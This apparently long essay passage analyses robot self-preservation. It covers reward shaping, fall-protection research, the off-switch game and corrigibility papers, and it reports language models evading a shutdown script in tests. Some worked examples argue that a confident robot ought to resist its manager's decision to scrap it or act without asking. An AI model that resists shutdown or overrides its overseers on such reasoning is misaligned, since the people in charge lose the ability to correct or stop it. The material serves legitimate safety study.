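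Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which added rewards avoid this problem. The Russell among them is the author of *Human Compatible*. Their method starts by giving every state of the world a number, called its potential and written Φ. When the program moves from state s to state s′, the added reward is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that sets how much the program values later rewards compared with immediate ones.

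Potential works like altitude. A walker who climbs a hill and comes back down has gained no height. Likewise, a bicycle that rides in a loop returns to the potential it started with, so without discounting its added rewards sum to zero. Over a complete run, the added rewards sum to the potential at the end minus the potential at the start, because the potentials in between cancel. The program can't change where it starts, so if every possible ending has the same potential, the added rewards have the same total whatever the program does and can't affect which policy is best.

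The condition on endings is easy to miss when one of them is destruction. Suppose the machine faces the two options from the table again, without discounting, and has a potential of 500 while it is intact and 0 once it is destroyed. It now loses 500 points if it is destroyed. If the run stops when the job is over, option A scores 100 minus an expected loss of 50, which is 50, while option B still scores 80. The machine chooses B, as it did with the survival bonus.

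To prevent this, the designer has to set the potential to 0 at the end of every run, including those the machine survives. A surviving machine then loses 500 points at the end of the job. Option A scores −400 and option B scores −420, so A is again ahead by 20.

With discounting, the gains that offset the penalty for destruction can come after the destruction. Suppose γ is 0.99, and the potential is 0 for an intact machine and −500 for a destroyed one. The machine loses 495 points when it is destroyed and then gains 5 points at every later step, forever. Discounted back to the moment of destruction, those gains are worth exactly 495 points. But if the training program stops counting when the machine breaks, the machine never receives those gains, and shaping that looked harmless gives it a real incentive to survive.

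This gives designers a safe way to teach a robot about falls. A penalty at the moment of a fall can help the robot learn sooner, and as long as the penalty cancels out later, the best policy stays the same. However, the guarantee covers only the best policy, so a robot that is still learning, or that never finds that policy, may protect itself more or less than it would have without the shaping.

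Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any added reward that doesn't come from a potential can make a worse policy look best, unless one assumes more about the environment. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* point out that the proof itself relies on an assumption about how the environment can behave, and that Jenner and colleagues later proved the converse under a weaker one. A survival bonus can still be harmless. In a warehouse where the safest route is always the quickest, a bonus of 500 would never change a decision. But a designer can seldom list in advance every situation a household robot will meet.

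### Counting people's concern once

Russell's note on animals implies, by analogy, that a survival term is also harmless if its weight exactly matches people's concern for the machine. Whether this is true depends on how the designer adds the term.

Suppose people would lose 300 if the machine were destroyed. Option A provides service worth 130, but its 10% chance of destruction brings an expected loss of 30, leaving the 100 in the table. Now suppose the designer removes people's concern from the calculation and gives the machine a survival term of 300 instead. Option A scores 130 plus 270 (90% of 300), or 400, and option B scores 80 plus 300, or 380. Option A is still ahead by 20, so the machine makes the same choice as before.

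If the designer leaves people's concern in the calculation and adds the survival term on top, the machine counts the same loss twice. Option A then scores 100 plus 270, or 370. Option B scores 380, and the machine makes the wrong choice. A survival term with exactly the right weight is therefore harmless only when it replaces people's concern. This mistake is easy to make with a machine that learns from people, because it may already have learned from their repair bills and complaints to count the loss.

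A built-in rule of self-preservation makes the most sense for a machine that can't learn what people prefer. A simple robot lawnmower can't find out how much its owner would mind a broken blade, so its maker has to estimate this and build the estimate in. That is reasonable, and it is close to what Asimov had in mind when he compared robots with tools. But the estimate becomes wrong when people's preferences change, and the maker can't tailor it to each owner.

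Russell's note also warns against giving every living animal equal weight, because Antarctic krill alone outnumber people by fifty thousand to one. Giving each robot a fixed survival bonus would raise a similar problem, and factories can build robots much faster than people have children. The hundredth spare robot in a warehouse would get the same bonus as the only robot at a remote clinic, although people would hardly notice the loss of the spare.

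### Asimov's laws as instructions to a language model

For decades, engineers had no way to program laws written in English. They can now put such rules into the instructions of a language model that directs a robot, and researchers call a list of these rules a robot constitution. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues tested Asimov's laws as a robot constitution at Google DeepMind in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025).

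The researchers drew their questions from pictures of homes and offices, hospital injury reports and invented dilemmas. They gave the model Gemini 1.5 Pro a situation and an instruction, asked whether the instruction violated the constitution, and compared its answers with human judgements of whether the instruction was undesirable. In an adversary test, they told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good, but still to follow its constitution strictly.

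| Constitution | Agreement with people, normal | Agreement, adversary | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Three Laws, amended once by a model | 83.0% | 56.5% | 69.7% |
| Best constitution written by a model | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

Asimov's Three Laws helped only slightly in the normal test and far more in the adversary test. Part of the advantage arises because a model with no constitution was asked to judge directly whether an instruction was undesirable, which is harder than checking it against a list. On the injury questions alone, the Three Laws lowered Gemini's score from 89.7% to 87.6% but raised GPT-4 Turbo's from 90.6% to 92.0%. The best constitution in the table was about 300,000 characters long, while Asimov's was 370.

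These scores are for the three laws together, so they don't show what the Third Law contributed. It may have contributed very little, because the Second Law puts orders above self-protection. If the model reads the laws strictly, an instruction that would wreck the robot doesn't violate the Third Law. The test also measured judgements about instructions, not how robots behaved when they were in danger themselves.

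Sermanet and colleagues print a sample of eighteen rules from one of the constitutions that models wrote from pictures. None requires the robot to protect its own existence, but one requires it to respect other people's privacy and property. Under that rule, a robot that counted its own body as its owner's property would have a reason to look after itself for the owner's sake.

*SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025) drew its questions from a model's memory of science fiction. Here the model judged possible actions by fictional machines, so the Third Law had more room to affect the answers. On answers where all the human raters agreed, the model scored 91.0% in the normal test with the Three Laws and 79.4% with no constitution. A single amendment to the laws raised the normal score to 95.8% but cut the adversary score from 70.9% to 45.0%. The study had only three raters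 and again tested the laws only as a set.

The researchers also had a model label the reasons for bad decisions by machines in 783 works of fiction. It attributed 5.1% of cases to self-preservation and 14.8% to misinterpreted directives. Writers choose plots for drama, so these figures are weak evidence about which failures to expect from real machines.

One generated rule shows how a concern for self-preservation can enter a constitution without anyone intending it. The model produced a rule from *R.U.R.*, Karel Čapek's 1920 play about a robot uprising, against starting violence toward people "unless in immediate self-defense". When the model reviewed the rule for ethical problems, it identified the exception as a loophole that could lead to people being hurt. By its fifth amendment, the rule forbade self-defence that posed any risk of harm to a human.

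## How working robots are made to avoid damage

Most working robots protect themselves without anything like a constitution. A robot vacuum cleaner that reaches the top of a staircase detects the drop and turns away. Cheap models such as iRobot's Roomba could already do this in 2009, when many far more expensive commercial robots could not fully protect their owners' investment.

Engineers have known how to build guarded motion since the 1960s. A person drives the robot, but onboard software blocks dangerous moves, such as driving into an obstacle, unless the driver explicitly orders them. By the late 1980s, engineers had developed this into reflexes that let a robot react on its own. But both needed extra sensors, which raised the price, and buyers were overconfident that trouble would be rare.

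Owners who are overconfident that their robot won't be damaged would mislead a robot that learns preferences from behaviour. Suppose a $40 sensor would prevent a 10% chance of a fall that costs the owner $980. The sensor is worth $98, but an owner who puts the chance at 1% will value it at $9.80 and not buy it. A robot that overlooked this misjudgment would wrongly infer that its owner hardly minds the damage.

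In 2009, bomb-disposal robots depended entirely on a remote operator for their safety. The operator dealt with a delay and a poor interface, often while tired or under stress, and could easily react too late. That year, two American researchers proposed an alternative to Asimov's Third Law that addressed this problem. Under their proposal, designers should give a robot enough autonomy to protect itself, provided that it can still hand over control smoothly to people or other machines. This links self-protection to human control but leaves open how much the robot's body is worth.

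Most humanoid robots respond to an emergency stop command by setting their target speed to zero, which can topple a robot that is running or has both feet off the ground. Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, trained a robot to choose how to stop, although it can't ignore the command. The robot estimates whether it can still come to rest upright. If it can't, it switches to damping mode, in which the joints resist movement without holding a pose, and lets itself fall. In simulation, the stopping policy brought the robot to rest upright from 96.4% of 179,650 starting states taken from recordings of human movement.

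### Learning to fall

Several research teams have recently trained humanoids to fall with less damage. *SafeFall* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does this for the Unitree G1, which is about 1.3 metres tall and weighs about 35 kilograms. A small neural network detects when the robot can no longer prevent a fall, and a second network then takes over and controls the fall.

The team trained the second network by reinforcement learning in simulation. It loses points for hitting the ground hard, for overloading its joints and for twisting its motors beyond their rated limits. The penalty for hitting the ground is

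C = (1/N) × Σ w<sub>i</sub>f<sub>i</sub> + 0.3 × max(w<sub>i</sub>f<sub>i</sub>)

where f<sub>i</sub> is the force on body part i beyond that part's own weight, w<sub>i</sub> is the part's sensitivity and N is the number of parts in contact. The average encourages the robot to spread the impact, and the last term adds a further penalty for the worst blow.

Meng and colleagues set the sensitivities according to what each part costs to replace and how much the robot needs it. The head and hands have a weight of 1,000, the shins and shoulders 1, and the torso, thighs and elbows 0.5. A 100-newton blow to one hand therefore incurs a penalty of 130,000 points, while a 1,000-newton blow to the torso incurs 650. In a sideways fall, the trained robot turns to land on its torso. In tests on the real machine, it braced with its elbows and flipped its hands out of the way.

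The team compared it in simulation with a robot that keeps trying to walk until it hits the ground, and with one that switches to damping mode.

| Measure in simulation | Keeps trying to walk | Damping mode | SafeFall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak joint torque (N·m) | 613 | 304 | 132 |
| Peak contact force (N) | 4,036 | 3,138 | 1,279 |
| Peak impulse (N·s) | 426 | 220 | 181 |
| Contact with protected parts | 99% | 56% | 0.7% |

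The paper's headline reductions, 78.4% in torque and 68.3% in contact force, use the walking robot as the baseline. Against damping mode, a more sensible baseline, the reductions are 57% and 59%. On a real G1, the researchers measured impulse, which is force added up over time. It was 22.1% lower than in damping mode, close to the 18% reduction in simulation, although the hardware measurement covered a longer interval. The hardware test therefore supports a useful but smaller benefit and doesn't confirm the large cuts in force.

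A badly chosen reward can make a robot's falls more damaging. In *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Lyu and Wang (2025) first rewarded a simulated G1 humanoid for bracing with its arms. It learned to push straight arms against the ground, which would probably have broken a real robot's joints. The reward encouraged bracing even when it defeated the purpose of preventing damage. When the researchers penalized impacts and overloaded joints instead, the robot learned to bend its arms into a triangle that spreads the shock.

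In *Robot Crash Course*, Strauch, Müller and colleagues (2025) at Disney Research weighted the parts of their two-legged robot according to how often earlier experiments had damaged them. The head had been damaged most often and got a weight of 4, followed by the shoulders at 3 and the elbows at 2. Everything else got a weight of 1. Their formula squares the weighted force, so a blow to the head is penalized 16 times as heavily as the same blow to a leg.

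To test whether such weights work, the researchers gave the robot's battery pack a weight of 5 in simulation and left every other part at 1. The 95th-percentile force on the battery during falls dropped from 3,322 to 811 newtons. They then repeatedly pushed a real robot over with a stick and found no noticeable damage. They didn't compare it with an untrained robot, which is understandable because the comparison might have been expensive.

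Some protection needs no decision by the robot. *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026) describes a humanoid that combined soft padding with learned ways of falling and survived repeated trials without structural damage. The padding provides the kind of durability Asimov had in mind when he compared robots with tools.

### Whose preferences the weights encode

The reasons for these weights mostly concern people. Shi and colleagues point out that a commercial robot with any broken part has to stop working and wait for repair, which costs money. The repair bill and the missed service are both part of the loss to people. But the researchers estimated that loss themselves, and the robot cannot check their estimates with its owner.

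The two teams that used the G1 also protected different parts of it. In *SafeFall*, Meng and colleagues treat the torso as one of the safest parts to land on and the hands as among the most precious. Shi and colleagues treat the torso, head and pelvis as critical, and their triangle puts more force on the wrists to spare the body. A laboratory that has fitted delicate robotic hands will want to protect them, while an owner with cheap rubber hands would do better to sacrifice them and save the torso.

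Neither robot can detect which kind of owner it has. If the owner replaces expensive hands with cheap ones, the *SafeFall* policy will keep protecting the hands until someone retrains it, which took about 280 hours on graphics processors the first time. Strauch and colleagues also have to set their weights before training. They suggest that a future version could let users change the weights during operation, for example to protect a part that is nearly worn out. An owner's wishes could then affect the next fall, but someone would still have to turn them into numbers.

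Besides limiting repair costs, the Disney robot's designers want its falls to look good, so they also reward it for ending in a pose that an artist has chosen. When they increased the penalty for impact, the robot fell more softly but matched the pose less accurately. Protecting the hardware therefore competes with pleasing an audience, whose preferences count much as those of Russell's passers-by do when they care whether a robot looks damaged.

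Copying how people move does not necessarily teach a robot what people would prefer it to protect. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations*, wanted to give humanoids "a single instinct for self-preservation". They started with five recordings of people falling and getting up, and added penalties for impacts. But human falls show what a human body needs to protect. As Shi and colleagues observe, people may sacrifice an arm or a leg to save the head, and their bodies can heal, whereas a robot's broken wrist stays broken until someone pays to fix it.

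None of these teams' rewards includes a term for people nearby, which is the most serious omission. A 35-kilogram robot that can choose how to land could choose to land on a toddler, whose soft body might even reduce the penalty for impact. A purely altruistic machine would smash its own head to avoid this. Shi and colleagues leave to future work the task of making the robot perceive its surroundings and take nearby objects into account when it falls. The omission is reasonable in a laboratory where everyone stands clear, but because of it nobody should use these policies unchanged in a family home.

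Meng and colleagues say their system works reliably only on flat or nearly flat ground, and that ledges and stairs often cause the worst damage. *Unified Perceptive Fall Safety for Humanoids* (2026) presents a policy that uses vision to fall and recover on varied terrain.

### When to give up on a flip

A robot can also protect itself by abandoning a risky task in time. In *Continue, Abort, or Fall*, Ju, Liu and colleagues (2026) let a humanoid in the middle of a flip finish it, give it up and try to land on its feet, or fall in a way that protects its head and hands.

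Fifty times a second, the robot estimates its chance of getting through the next second without falling if it continues the flip. It continues while this estimate is above 0.2. Otherwise, it tries to land on its feet if it estimates the chance of a safe landing at above 0.87, and takes the protective fall if not. Once it abandons the flip, it can't resume it.

In simulation with random disturbances, this reduced the share of flips in which a G1 hit its head from 27.7% to 1.6%, while the share of successful flips fell only from 62.1% to 59.6%. In 18 hardware trials on another humanoid, the LimX Oli, the option the robot chose achieved its aim 15 times.

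They also trained a single network that earned points for the flip and lost points for damage. They tested eight weights for the damage penalty, but the best version still hit its head in 24.0% of attempts. Penalizing damage was not enough, because the network also had to learn when to switch from flipping to protecting itself.

The 0.2 threshold implies a judgement about what the flip is worth. Suppose the robot's estimates are accurate and giving up always leads to a safe landing. Let v be the chance of success if the robot continues, F the value of a completed flip to people, and L their loss if the robot falls. Continuing is better when

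v × F > (1 − v) × L

or, rearranged, when v is greater than L/(F + L). A threshold of 0.2 is therefore right only if the flip is worth four times as much as the loss from a fall. That might be true in front of a paying audience, but it is unlikely on a practice run.

Ju and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.2 so that the robot would interrupt no more than 1% of the attempts that would have gone well, not by estimating what a flip was worth. For the hardware trials they raised it to 0.3 so that the robot would use its backup options more often, which implies that a flip is worth about 2.3 times the loss from a fall. An engineer can thus adjust the robot's caution without retraining it, but the robot can't change the threshold itself, for example to be more cautious in a rehearsal than in a show.

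### Keeping away from people

People can damage robots too. Brščić, Kidokoro and colleagues (2015), in *Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots*, studied a robot in a shopping mall, where children repeatedly blocked its path and sometimes kicked or punched it. The researchers used cases they had observed to build a statistical model of when abuse was likely, based on factors such as how long children had been with the robot and whether adults were near. The robot combined this model with a simulation of how pedestrians would move, and headed toward adults or busier areas before abuse started. Children abused the robot less often when the researchers tried this in the mall.

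The robot estimated the danger from the situation, but the researchers had decided in advance that it should leave when the danger was high. Leaving also has a drawback, because some of the children it avoids would only have played with it. Most of the 23 children interviewed after seriously abusing a robot in a mall said they were curious about its reactions or enjoyed what they were doing. A machine that served everyone's preferences would give some weight to their curiosity, and might look for a way to satisfy it without letting them kick the machine.

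Another team's robot offers a possible compromise. It has a shell, and when children mistreat it, it pulls in its head and limbs and stops interacting for a while. When the pause was a suitable length, this reduced the abuse and kept the children interested. The robot stays where it is, so well-behaved children only have to wait for the pause to end before they can interact with it again.

ROBIN, a life-sized social robot, uses a cruder rule to protect itself. *Real-time Emotion Appraisal with Circumplex Model for Human-Robot Interaction* (Paplu, Mishra and Berns, 2022) ranks the robot's motives, with obedience to humans first and "Self Preservation" second, ahead of conversation and entertainment. This matches the order of Asimov's Second and Third Laws. Self-preservation takes over when someone comes too close and stays active until the person steps back. Because the rule uses distance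 as its measure of danger, a child who wants a hug triggers the same motive as one who wants to knock the robot over.

### Robots built to be lost

Military robots are the opposite case. Singer (2009), in *Isaac Asimov’s Laws of Robotics Are Wrong*, argues that armies often use robots because they can send them on missions to be "killed", a purpose that a survival instinct would defeat.

That is a good argument against built-in self-preservation, but derived self-protection would let the robot enter the minefield. Suppose a mine-clearing robot costs $150,000 and has a 30% chance of being destroyed while it clears a path. The expected loss is $45,000, leaving aside any attachment the soldiers may have to it. If a person doing the same job would face a 1% risk of death, the expected harm would be $142,000 at the official US value of a statistical life, so the robot should go instead.

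A mine-clearing robot should still avoid ditches on its way to the minefield. Losing it in a ditch would save nobody and might leave a person to clear the mines. A robot indifferent to damage would be less useful to the soldiers than one that protected itself until it was worth losing.

Designers can also make a robot expendable by making it cheap. If a robot costs $1,000 and a $500 sensor would prevent a 10% chance of losing it over its working life, the sensor would save only $100 on average and isn't worth fitting. The designer makes this decision on people's behalf, and it works well as long as the robot stays cheap and easy to replace. If supplies run out in the middle of a campaign, the remaining robots won't become more careful even though each is now more valuable.

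As they operate, the humanoids and the mall robot estimate the chance of harm and how far a change of behaviour would reduce it. Designers decide in advance how much the damage matters and how much of the task is worth giving up to avoid it. Preferences therefore shape today's self-protection, but they are mostly the designers' guesses about what owners want. With the same software, a G1 with ten spares in the next room would give up a task at the same level of risk as a G1 that is the only robot at a remote clinic.

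## When the owner wants the machine risked, switched off or scrapped

A purely altruistic machine would treat its owner's decision to switch it off, send it into danger or scrap it as evidence of whether people still want it intact. Its designers could only guess what the owner would decide. If the owner and everyone else would rather be rid of the machine, it no longer has a reason to protect itself. Deference, which means letting a person's decision stand, therefore rests on the same premise as derived self-protection. But an order is imperfect evidence, because the person giving it may be mistaken, drunk or not the owner.

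### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turns this argument into a small mathematical model. A robot is considering an action but doesn't know U, the action's value to a person. It can act at once and bypass the person, for example by disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce its plan and wait for the person to let it go ahead or switch it off. The robot's only aim is to do what is best for the person.

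Suppose the person knows U, allows the action when U is positive, and stops the robot when U is negative. Let B be the expected benefit of the action, which is the chance that U is positive times its average size in those cases. Let H be the expected harm, calculated the same way for negative values. Acting is worth B − H, switching off is worth 0, and waiting is worth B because the person prevents the harm. Waiting is never worse than acting or switching off, and it is better than both if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

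The household robot might be vacuuming one evening when its owner walks over to the off switch. The robot estimates a 70% chance that staying on is worth $60 to the family, who may want clean floors for their guests, and a 30% chance that it is worth −$100 because the noise will keep the baby awake. The expected benefit, B, is therefore $42, and the expected harm, H, is $30. Blocking the switch is worth B − H, or $12. Leaving it alone is worth the full $42 if the owner turns the robot off only when staying on would do harm.

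This works because the owner's decision depends on whether the noise matters. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast such a decision with a bolt of lightning, which would stop the robot for no reason. If a loose wire had a 50% chance of cutting the power at random, leaving the wire alone would be worth only $6, so the robot would do better to fix it.

A built-in bonus for staying on can reverse the result. If the bonus is worth s dollars, blocking the switch scores 12 + s. Waiting scores 42 + 0.7s, because the robot expects only a 70% chance that the owner will leave it on. Waiting scores higher only if s is below 100. Above that, the robot would block the switch even if it knew that the baby was awake, since the bonus would outweigh the $100 of harm. Derived self-protection adds no such bonus, because whatever the robot's continued operation is worth to people is already included in the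 $60 and the −$100.

As with the risky shortcut, the robot shouldn't seek out its owner if interrupting them would cost more than the $30 of harm it might prevent. *The Oversight Game* (2025) studies how to allocate limited human oversight. The cost of an interruption can excuse a robot from asking, but the robot should still let itself be switched off, because not interfering with the off switch takes none of the owner's time.

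### Owners who make mistakes

Now suppose that the owner makes the wrong choice at rate e, whether or not the noise matters. Leaving the switch alone is then worth 42 − 72e dollars, since a mistake either loses $60 of cleaning or lets through $100 of harm. This is more than $12 as long as e is below about 0.42. In general, if the robot expects more benefit than harm from carrying on, it should defer while

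e < H / (B + H)

The limit is never above one half, and it falls toward zero as the robot becomes sure it is right. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) presents this trade-off as a comparison between the machine's confidence in its own judgement and its confidence in the person's. People may choose badly because their preferences are inconsistent, or because they can't process information fast enough, as in stock trades that take milliseconds.

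*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) shows that even a small rate of misleading answers can make it better for a machine not to ask its owner. In its example, an AI assistant called Rob is considering booking a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking is worth 40.5 if Alice's answers are reliable. If her answers mislead Rob more than about 1.2% of the time, it does better not to ask. They might mislead it because the line is noisy, or because Alice is lying or deceiving herself. Neth adapted the example from *Human Compatible*, where the range is −40 to 60 and Rob has far more reason to ask.

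The same formula gives an uncomfortable result for the robot at the remote clinic, whose loss could cost patients $1.46 million in missed service over a year. Suppose the manager decides to scrap it. The robot estimates a 90% chance that it works properly and a 10% chance that it has a fault that would cost patients $100,000.

| Case | Expected benefit of carrying on | Expected harm | Highest error rate for deference |
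|---|---|---|---|
| Evening vacuuming | $42 | $30 | 41.7% |
| Russell's hotel | 18 | 8 | 30.8% |
| Neth's hotel | 40.5 | 0.5 | 1.2% |
| Clinic robot | $1,314,000 | $10,000 | 0.8% |
| Clinic robot, with a 1% chance of disaster | $1,299,400 | $436,000 | 25.1% |

On the first set of figures, the clinic robot should resist unless the manager is almost never wrong, because the robot is confident that it does far more good than harm. A machine can therefore have the least reason to obey people when they badly need it and it is confident that they do. High stakes alone don't have this effect, since multiplying the benefit and the harm by a thousand would leave the limit unchanged.

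However, the robot has probably left something out. The last row moves 1% of the probability to a fault that causes wrong transfusions and kills three patients, with each death valued at the official US figure of $14.2 million. The robot should then defer even if the manager is wrong up to a quarter of the time. Its decision depends heavily on the probability of a rare event, which it can hardly know.

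### What a request to stop reveals

Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that a request to shut down is itself a credible sign of such trouble. The paper is partly a response to *The shutdown problem*, in which Thornley (2024) proved that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of a shutdown button. Roughly, an agent that expects better results if nobody presses the button will try to stop people from pressing it. Thorstad replies that a request can change what an agent prefers. A dog may want to eat something disgusting, but prefer to drop it once its owner asks.

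Before the owner tries to switch off the vacuuming robot, staying on is worth $12. If an owner who errs 10% of the time then tries to switch it off, the chance that the noise matters rises from 30% to 79%, and the value of staying on falls to −$67. A purely altruistic robot would then want to stop. A built-in bonus of more than $67 for staying on would remove that incentive.

The reply assumes that the machine cares what people want. Thorstad reviews tests in which Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would run a shutdown script. Three models released in 2025 (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) avoided the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the researchers told the models to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4.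 A team at Google DeepMind later eliminated the behaviour in three models by explaining how to comply.

Thorstad considers this weak evidence that models resist shutdown when both the request and the reason for it are clear. That seems right, since at first the models, much like Russell's coffee robot, had a task to finish and no indication that anyone would mind if they carried on. Still, Grok 4's 72% shows that a plain request doesn't always work.

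### Can uncertainty guarantee deference?

So far the error rate has been the same however much is at stake, but people usually take more care over important decisions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also modelled a person who errs mostly when little depends on the choice. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, worked out exactly when a robot should defer to such a person, if its beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. It should defer when

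|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β)

where β measures how erratic the person is. At β = 0 the person always chooses correctly, and as β grows their choices approach coin tosses.

A bell curve with the same mean and spread as the vacuuming example has μ = 12 and σ of about 73. The robot should then defer until β reaches 224, where the owner would wrongly switch off a robot worth $60 to them 43% of the time. If the robot has learned enough to cut σ to 20, the limit on β drops to about 17. The robot should then defer only if the owner would be right at least 97% of the time when $60 is at stake.

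Agrawal and colleagues also found that robots that would each defer when alone may not defer as a group. If the values of two robots' actions add up, robots that would each defer alone will also defer together. They may not if one robot's action changes the value of the other's, as it might if they were carrying a piano downstairs.

A robot with no uncertainty has no reason to defer to a fallible person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved this for their game, and *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves it for a different model of human error. *The Veto Variable* (2026) also accepts that deference weakens when the person is irrational or the machine is overconfident, but argues that it persists when the machine's uncertainty is well founded and its model of people is correct.

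Neth is more pessimistic. Rob always has reason to listen to Alice, because it can ignore her answer, but if it defers, it must follow it. With a 2% error rate, listening is worth 40 and deferring slightly less. Rob's choice depends on its prior beliefs about Alice, and designers may find those as hard to get right as a fixed objective, a problem the off-switch game was supposed to reduce.

One reply is that Rob gains very little by bypassing Alice. At a 2% error rate the gain is about 0.3 on a booking worth 40, and people generally dislike losing the final say. If being bypassed bothers Alice as much as losing 1 unit, Rob should defer up to an error rate of 3.7%, and if it bothers her as much as losing 10, up to about 26%. Her annoyance therefore gives Rob reason to defer over a wider range of error rates, but it doesn't guarantee deference, because Rob has to learn how much she minds. Neth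 responds more generally that even if refusals were rare, a single one could do irreversible harm.

### A machine with the wrong picture of people

A robot becomes less uncertain about its owner's preferences as it learns. Russell acknowledges that it may eventually stop deferring to the owner altogether, which is harmless if it has learned the owner's true preferences. But if it ruled those preferences out from the start, it can become certain of something false. For example, if a paperclip is worth 12 cents to the owner, Harriet, but the robot assumes the value is between 25 and 75 cents, it will eventually settle on 25.

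The same mistake could make a robot refuse to let its owner scrap it. Suppose the household robot can represent only repair bills, missed service and distress at damage. Its owner wants to get rid of it because it nursed her husband through his last illness and she can't bear to look at it. The robot can't represent that reason, so it treats her order as a mistake. If she repeats the order, it may only conclude that her orders are often mistaken.

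*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes scenarios in which programmers' errors in the reward function remove a machine's incentive to follow shutdown commands. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) simulated robots that learned from orders. The robots obeyed too little when their models left out something the person cared about, and obeyed more when their models included things the person didn't care about. It is therefore safer for a robot's model to include too many possible human concerns than too few.

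Milli and colleagues also suggest a way for a robot to detect that its model of human preferences is flawed. A robot that always adopts whichever preferences best explain its orders so far should almost always follow the first order it receives. If it is about to disobey that order, its model is probably missing something, and it should obey. They prove that a robot with a perfect model does better than a blindly obedient one whenever people are not perfectly rational. But since real models will be wrong, they recommend erring on the side of obedience for now.

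*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) notes that the off-switch result applies only to a machine that already tries to maximize a person's utility, and that building one is a difficult open problem. The criticism is fair, and it applies equally to derived self-protection.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can guarantee every standard form of openness to correction in every environment where the machine can replace its future rewards with a higher constant. Russell's distinction between a reward and the signal that reports it offers a partial answer. If the reward is how well people's preferences are satisfied, tampering with the signal only destroys information, but the machine could still try to change the preferences themselves.

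### When the machine knows more than its owner

Even a perfectly rational person can make a bad decision because they lack information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an assistant has code that deletes files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

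| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for the user's decision, the user does best by allowing the code to run only on version 2.0, a policy worth 1 on average. The pair do better, at 1.75, if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. So the assistant should sometimes act without asking, even when the user is rational and shares its interests.

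The result changes if the assistant can tell the user which code it has. The user can then allow the two good combinations and stop the two bad ones, which is worth 2. Garber and colleagues prove that whenever a machine can pass on everything it has observed, always deferring is among the best policies. There is no such guarantee when it can pass on only part of what it has observed. In some of their games, a machine that always deferred hardly ever defers once it can send one more kind of message, though the person does no worse overall.

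### An owner who thinks the machine is broken

Suppose the household robot's arm stops working. Its owner assumes the motor has burned out and decides to scrap the robot, but the robot has traced the fault to a $20 fuse. It should tell the owner, since that takes a minute and could save the family about $6,000. It may also object that scrapping it looks like a mistake. But it should admit how unsure it is, because whatever damaged the arm may also have damaged the robot's ability to find faults.

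The robot may ask the owner to wait for a repairer, but if it hides in the garage until the recycling lorry has gone, it makes the decision for the owner. In the off-switch game, hiding counts as acting. The robot also has less reason to resist once it has explained about the fuse, because the owner is then less likely to be wrong. If the owner still wants to scrap it, they probably have a reason that the robot doesn't know about.

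*Corrigibility Transformation* cites two conditions from Carey and Everitt (2023). The first is that a machine should keep people informed enough to request a shutdown when that would help them. A robot must therefore report faults that would make its owner want to scrap it, as well as those that would persuade the owner to keep it. The second is that the machine should ensure that shutting down causes no harm. This justifies a short delay, so a robot holding a pan of boiling water should put it down before shutting down.

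### An owner who sends the machine into a fire

When an owner tells the household robot to fetch a photo album from a burning house, the order is evidence of how much the album matters to the owner. If the fire has a 60% chance of destroying the robot, the expected loss is $3,720. The robot might have guessed that an old album was worth far less, but the owner can judge that better.

An order is also evidence of what the person giving it believes. In Russell's example, Harriet asks Robbie to fetch coffee, which suggests she thinks there is some nearby at a reasonable price. If the nearest cup is two hundred miles away, Robbie should tell her before setting off. Similarly, the owner of the album may believe the stairs are still standing. If the robot can see that they have collapsed, it should say so and let the owner decide again. If the owner already knows about the danger, the robot should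 go.

An owner can give up only what belongs to them. If the clinic's manager sent the blood-testing robot after the album, patients would bear most of the loss, and the manager's willingness to take the risk would be little evidence that they were willing too. The robot should point this out, and it would have a strong reason to refuse if the manager insisted.

### A thief, a drunk and a child

A thief who tells a robot to get into a van and switch itself off has no more claim to obedience than the young men who wanted to take Andrew apart. The thief's order is no evidence of what the owner wants, so the robot can refuse and call the owner.

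Strangers may still have good reasons to stop a robot, for example if it is about to roll over someone's foot. If a needless stop costs $1 and preventing a minor injury is worth $42,600, the robot should stop whenever the chance that the stranger is right exceeds about one in 43,000. So it makes sense to let almost anyone pause a robot but to let very few people scrap it. A thief could exploit the pause, which is a good reason to keep the robot's alarm and phone connection working while it is stopped.

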